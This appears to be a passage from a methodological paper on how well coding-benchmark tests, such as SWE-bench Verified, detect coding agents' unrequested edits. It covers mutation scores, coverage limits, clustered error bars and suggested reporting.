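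Gopinath and colleagues' rule doesn't require the mutants' outcomes to be independent, because they draw mutants at random from one program's full list and keep the tests fixed. The usual advice about mutants that share a task applies when the researcher selects tasks and then takes a few mutants from each, as is common in benchmark studies. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes the same distinction between a random sample from the whole population, which suits ordinary standard errors, and a sample of groups, which needs clustered ones.

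### An upper bound when the shares are unknown

A researcher who doesn't know which classes agents' edits fall into can use the highest class score, instead of the average, as an upper bound on *D*. *D* is a weighted average of the *dᵢ*, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If mutants are at least as easy to catch in every class (*kᵢ* ≥ *dᵢ*), *D* cannot exceed the largest *kᵢ* either, whatever the shares are.

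If Goel and colleagues' results are divided by type of mutation, the highest score is 88.5%, for changed conditions. If they are divided into needed and unneeded code, the highest score is 83.4%. Neither figure is corrected for equivalent mutants or sampling error.

Finer classes tend to raise this limit. If each mutant is its own class, the highest class score is 100% and the limit is uninformative. Coarse classes give a lower limit but can hide differences within a class. For example, "code that the tests need" includes both the central condition of a fix and the wording of its error message.

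The average score also needs a large correction if it is to serve as an upper bound. For SWE-bench Verified, the upper end of the published interval is 80.5%, and up to 220 of the 1,962 mutants could be equivalent. Allowing for both raises the limit from 77.1% to roughly 91%:

80.5% ÷ (1 − 220/1,962) ≈ 91%

This calculation is rough because the possible number of equivalent mutants also varies between samples. It applies only to edits that change behaviour, and it still assumes matching shares and mutants that are easy enough to catch.

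### A limit that does not depend on mutants

Let *R* be the share of unrequested edits that can alter what the task tests execute. The tests cannot catch any of the other edits, so

*D* ≤ *R*

This limit follows from the coverage argument and requires no assumption about how mutants compare with agents' edits. A hypothetical set of 100 unrequested edits illustrates it.

| Kind of edit | Number | Edits that can affect a task test | Expected catches |
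|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation or formatting | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Additions that nothing uses | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to code that no task test runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to code that the tests run, where they kill 60% of mutants | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 18 |

The tests can catch at most 30% of these edits. The estimate of 18% is less certain, because it assumes that the tests catch edits in tested code as often as they kill mutants there. Neither figure depends on the mutation score inside the patch. Even if the tests kill 77% or 95% of the mutants on the lines the fix changed, they cannot catch the other 70 edits.

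Both figures depend on which edits are counted. Leaving out documentation and formatting edits raises the limit to 30 of 70 edits (43%) and the estimate to 18 of 70 (26%). A published detection rate is hard to interpret if readers don't know which edits it includes.

To calculate *R* for real patches, the researcher would trace the task tests on the program with and without each edit. Coverage of the original program alone would miss cases such as an added method that overrides an inherited one.

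An estimate of *R* needs rejected patches as well as accepted ones. Goel and colleagues found that only 21% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were code, but their sample includes only accepted patches, so *R* should not be taken from it. Suppose the accepted patches contained 100 extra edits, of which 21 were code, and the benchmark rejected another 40 code edits that broke a test. Code would then make up 61 of 140 extra edits, or 44%.

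### Reweighting the measured scores

A change in the assumed mix of edits can move the SWE-bench Verified score a long way. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the task tests killed 83.4% of mutants in needed code and 31.2% in unneeded code. If a share *u* of the edits falls in unneeded code, the reweighted score is

*M*(*u*) = 83.4% − 52.2% × *u*

The table applies this formula to several values of *u*. The scores in the top and bottom rows come from the experiment, and the two in between are calculated.

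| Assumed mix | Share in unneeded code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,962 mutants that the researchers ran | 12.1% | 77.1% |
| All 96,790 mutants in the catalogue (77,549 needed, 19,241 unneeded) | 19.9% | 73.0% |
| Half in each | 50% | 57.3% |
| All in unneeded code | 100% | 31.2% |

The 73.0% is not an estimate for the full catalogue, which also contains different types of mutation.

The mix varies by agent too. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of the places a tool could mutate in GPT-5.6 Terra's code were in unneeded code, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same formula gives 78% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 63% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. This assumes that, within each class, the tests kill the same share of mutants in both models' code, which nobody has checked. Still, a 15-point difference from the mix alone suggests that one score per benchmark is not enough.

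The 31.2% in the bottom row measures further damage to code that had already passed the tests, so it is not a detection rate for agents' own unrequested edits.

The score for unneeded code is also the least precise. The tests killed 74 of 237 mutants there, which gives a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for a proportion) of 25.7% to 37.4%. This interval assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they aren't, because mutants of the same task are run against the same tests.

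*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale. It equals the ordinary standard error if outcomes within a group are unrelated, and counts each group as a single observation if they always agree. Goel and colleagues don't report how many tasks the 237 mutants came from, but four per task would mean about 59 tasks. With a within-task correlation of 0.4, roughly what their overall interval implies, the interval would widen to about 22–40%. If mutants of the same task always had the same outcome, it would be about 19–43%. The upper limit for this class would therefore be around 40%, even before correcting for equivalent mutants.

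### Two meanings of "could ever detect"

A mutation score applies to a benchmark's present tests. Adding tests can raise the score, so it is not an upper bound on the share of edits that better tests would catch. The share a benchmark "could ever detect" is therefore ambiguous, since it might refer to the present tests or to any tests that someone could write for the benchmark.

In Goel and colleagues' study, the agents' own tests killed mutants that the task tests had missed, 80 in needed code and 22 in unneeded code. Adding those tests to the benchmark would raise the mutation score from 83.4% to at least 88.0% in needed code and from 31.2% to at least 40.5% in unneeded code.

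For the 100 invented edits, the limit depends on which tests the researcher has in mind:

- The present tests run code that 30 of the edits affect, so they can catch at most 30.
- New tests that someone writes before seeing the patch could also run the 20 edits in untested code, for a total of 50.
- Tests that someone writes after reading the patch could call the 20 unused additions as well, for a total of 70.

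The last two totals assume that all of those edits change behaviour. Agents can also add things that a test writer could not predict without seeing the patch. If an agent gives `page_slice` a new argument called `clamp`, a developer writing tests in advance would have no reason to use that name. A benchmark with fixed tests cannot test such an addition, however many tests it has, but behavioural probes can because the model that writes them reads the patch first.

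The remaining 30 edits change only documentation or formatting. A program that compares the text of the files would catch these, but it would also flag every other change in the patch, including the requested fix.

### What a failing test does not show

A failing test shows only that the patched program doesn't behave as the test requires. The cause may be an unrequested edit, a mistake in the fix itself, or a test that is too strict. When tests reject a patch that is equivalent to the reference patch, Yu and colleagues count this as an error in the tests. Counting every failure as a caught unrequested edit would therefore make *D* too high.

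The benchmark also gives a single verdict on the whole patch. Imagine that an agent submits a fix for the date parser together with a type check and a renamed variable, and a pass-to-pass test fails. Any of the changes might be responsible. The researcher can remove the changes one at a time and see whether the test passes again, but this has two weaknesses:

- If the fix and the type check each break the test, removing either one leaves it failing, so neither appears to be the cause.
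- Two changes may cancel out. An agent may change what a function returns and update every caller to match. The tests pass with both edits and fail if either is missing, so they appear to need edits that nobody requested.

Testing every combination would settle such cases, but a patch with 10 separate changes has 1,024 combinations. Delta debugging, a standard method for finding which changes cause a failure, usually needs far fewer runs.

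A limit on *D* also doesn't limit the share of patches that the tests reject. If a patch contains *n* unrequested edits and the tests catch each one independently with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of them causes a failure is

1 − (1 − *d*)*ⁿ*

If the tests catch an estimated 18% of unrequested edits and each patch contains three, a benchmark could reject about 45% of such patches. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that the tests catch most unrequested edits, though people often make that mistake.

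### What a benchmark could report

One overall mutation score omits the information a reader needs to apply it to a particular agent. A more useful report would give separate scores by region and type of change, along with the coverage for each region. The figures below are invented.

| Region | Lines that the task tests run | Mutants killed, of those on lines the tests run | Mutants killed, of all in the region |
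|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that the fix touches | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Rest of the same files | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Rest of the repository | 20% | 50% | 10% |

A reader who knows where an agent makes unrequested code edits can combine these figures. If 70% of the edits are in functions that the fix touches, 20% are in the rest of the same files and 10% are elsewhere, the coverage limit is 77% and the estimated detection rate is 59%. If the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the limit is 46% and the estimate is 30%. These calculations assume that the tests are no more likely to run an edited line than any other line. Checking each edit against the coverage data would remove the need for that assumption.

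The table includes both kinds of kill rate because they can differ a great deal. In one result from *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, the tests killed 26.09% of all mutants but 41.38% of the mutants they ran, which implies that they ran about 63% of the mutants. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also reports both rates. The rate for mutants that the tests ran measures how well the tests check the code they reach, but it would greatly overstate detection in a repository they mostly don't reach.

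The changes should include deletions and additions as well as small alterations. Testing whole-function deletions is quick because there are few of them per function. On the Java project Spoon, Descartes, which removes whole function bodies, finished in less than two and a half hours, while Gregor, which makes small alterations, took nearly 57 hours. Additions are harder because mutation operators don't produce them. A language model could write plausible guards and options for the researcher to insert, as long as the researcher doesn't show it the tests or ask it to pass them.

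Small classes need confidence limits, especially if the tests kill nothing in them. The Wilson upper limit for zero kills among *n* mutants is

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

If the tests kill none of 20 mutants in a region, the data are compatible with a kill rate of up to 16%. The value of *n* is easy to get wrong. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls agents, used this formula for a check that had wrongly accepted none of 209 defective mutants, and put the error rate at no more than 1.8%. An earlier version had given 1.4% because it also counted 62 harmless mutants, which the check could not have wrongly accepted. Counting equivalent mutants would cause the same error in a benchmark's report.

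*Bounded Loops* also treats the separate rates for its two sets of mutants as the main results, because a program generated one set by fixed rules and the other was written specially. A benchmark could likewise treat the rate for each of its classes as a main result and give the overall score only for convenience.

The best option would be a file that lists every mutant's location and type, whether the task tests ran it, and which fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests killed it. Other researchers could then calculate a new score for each agent without rerunning the mutants.
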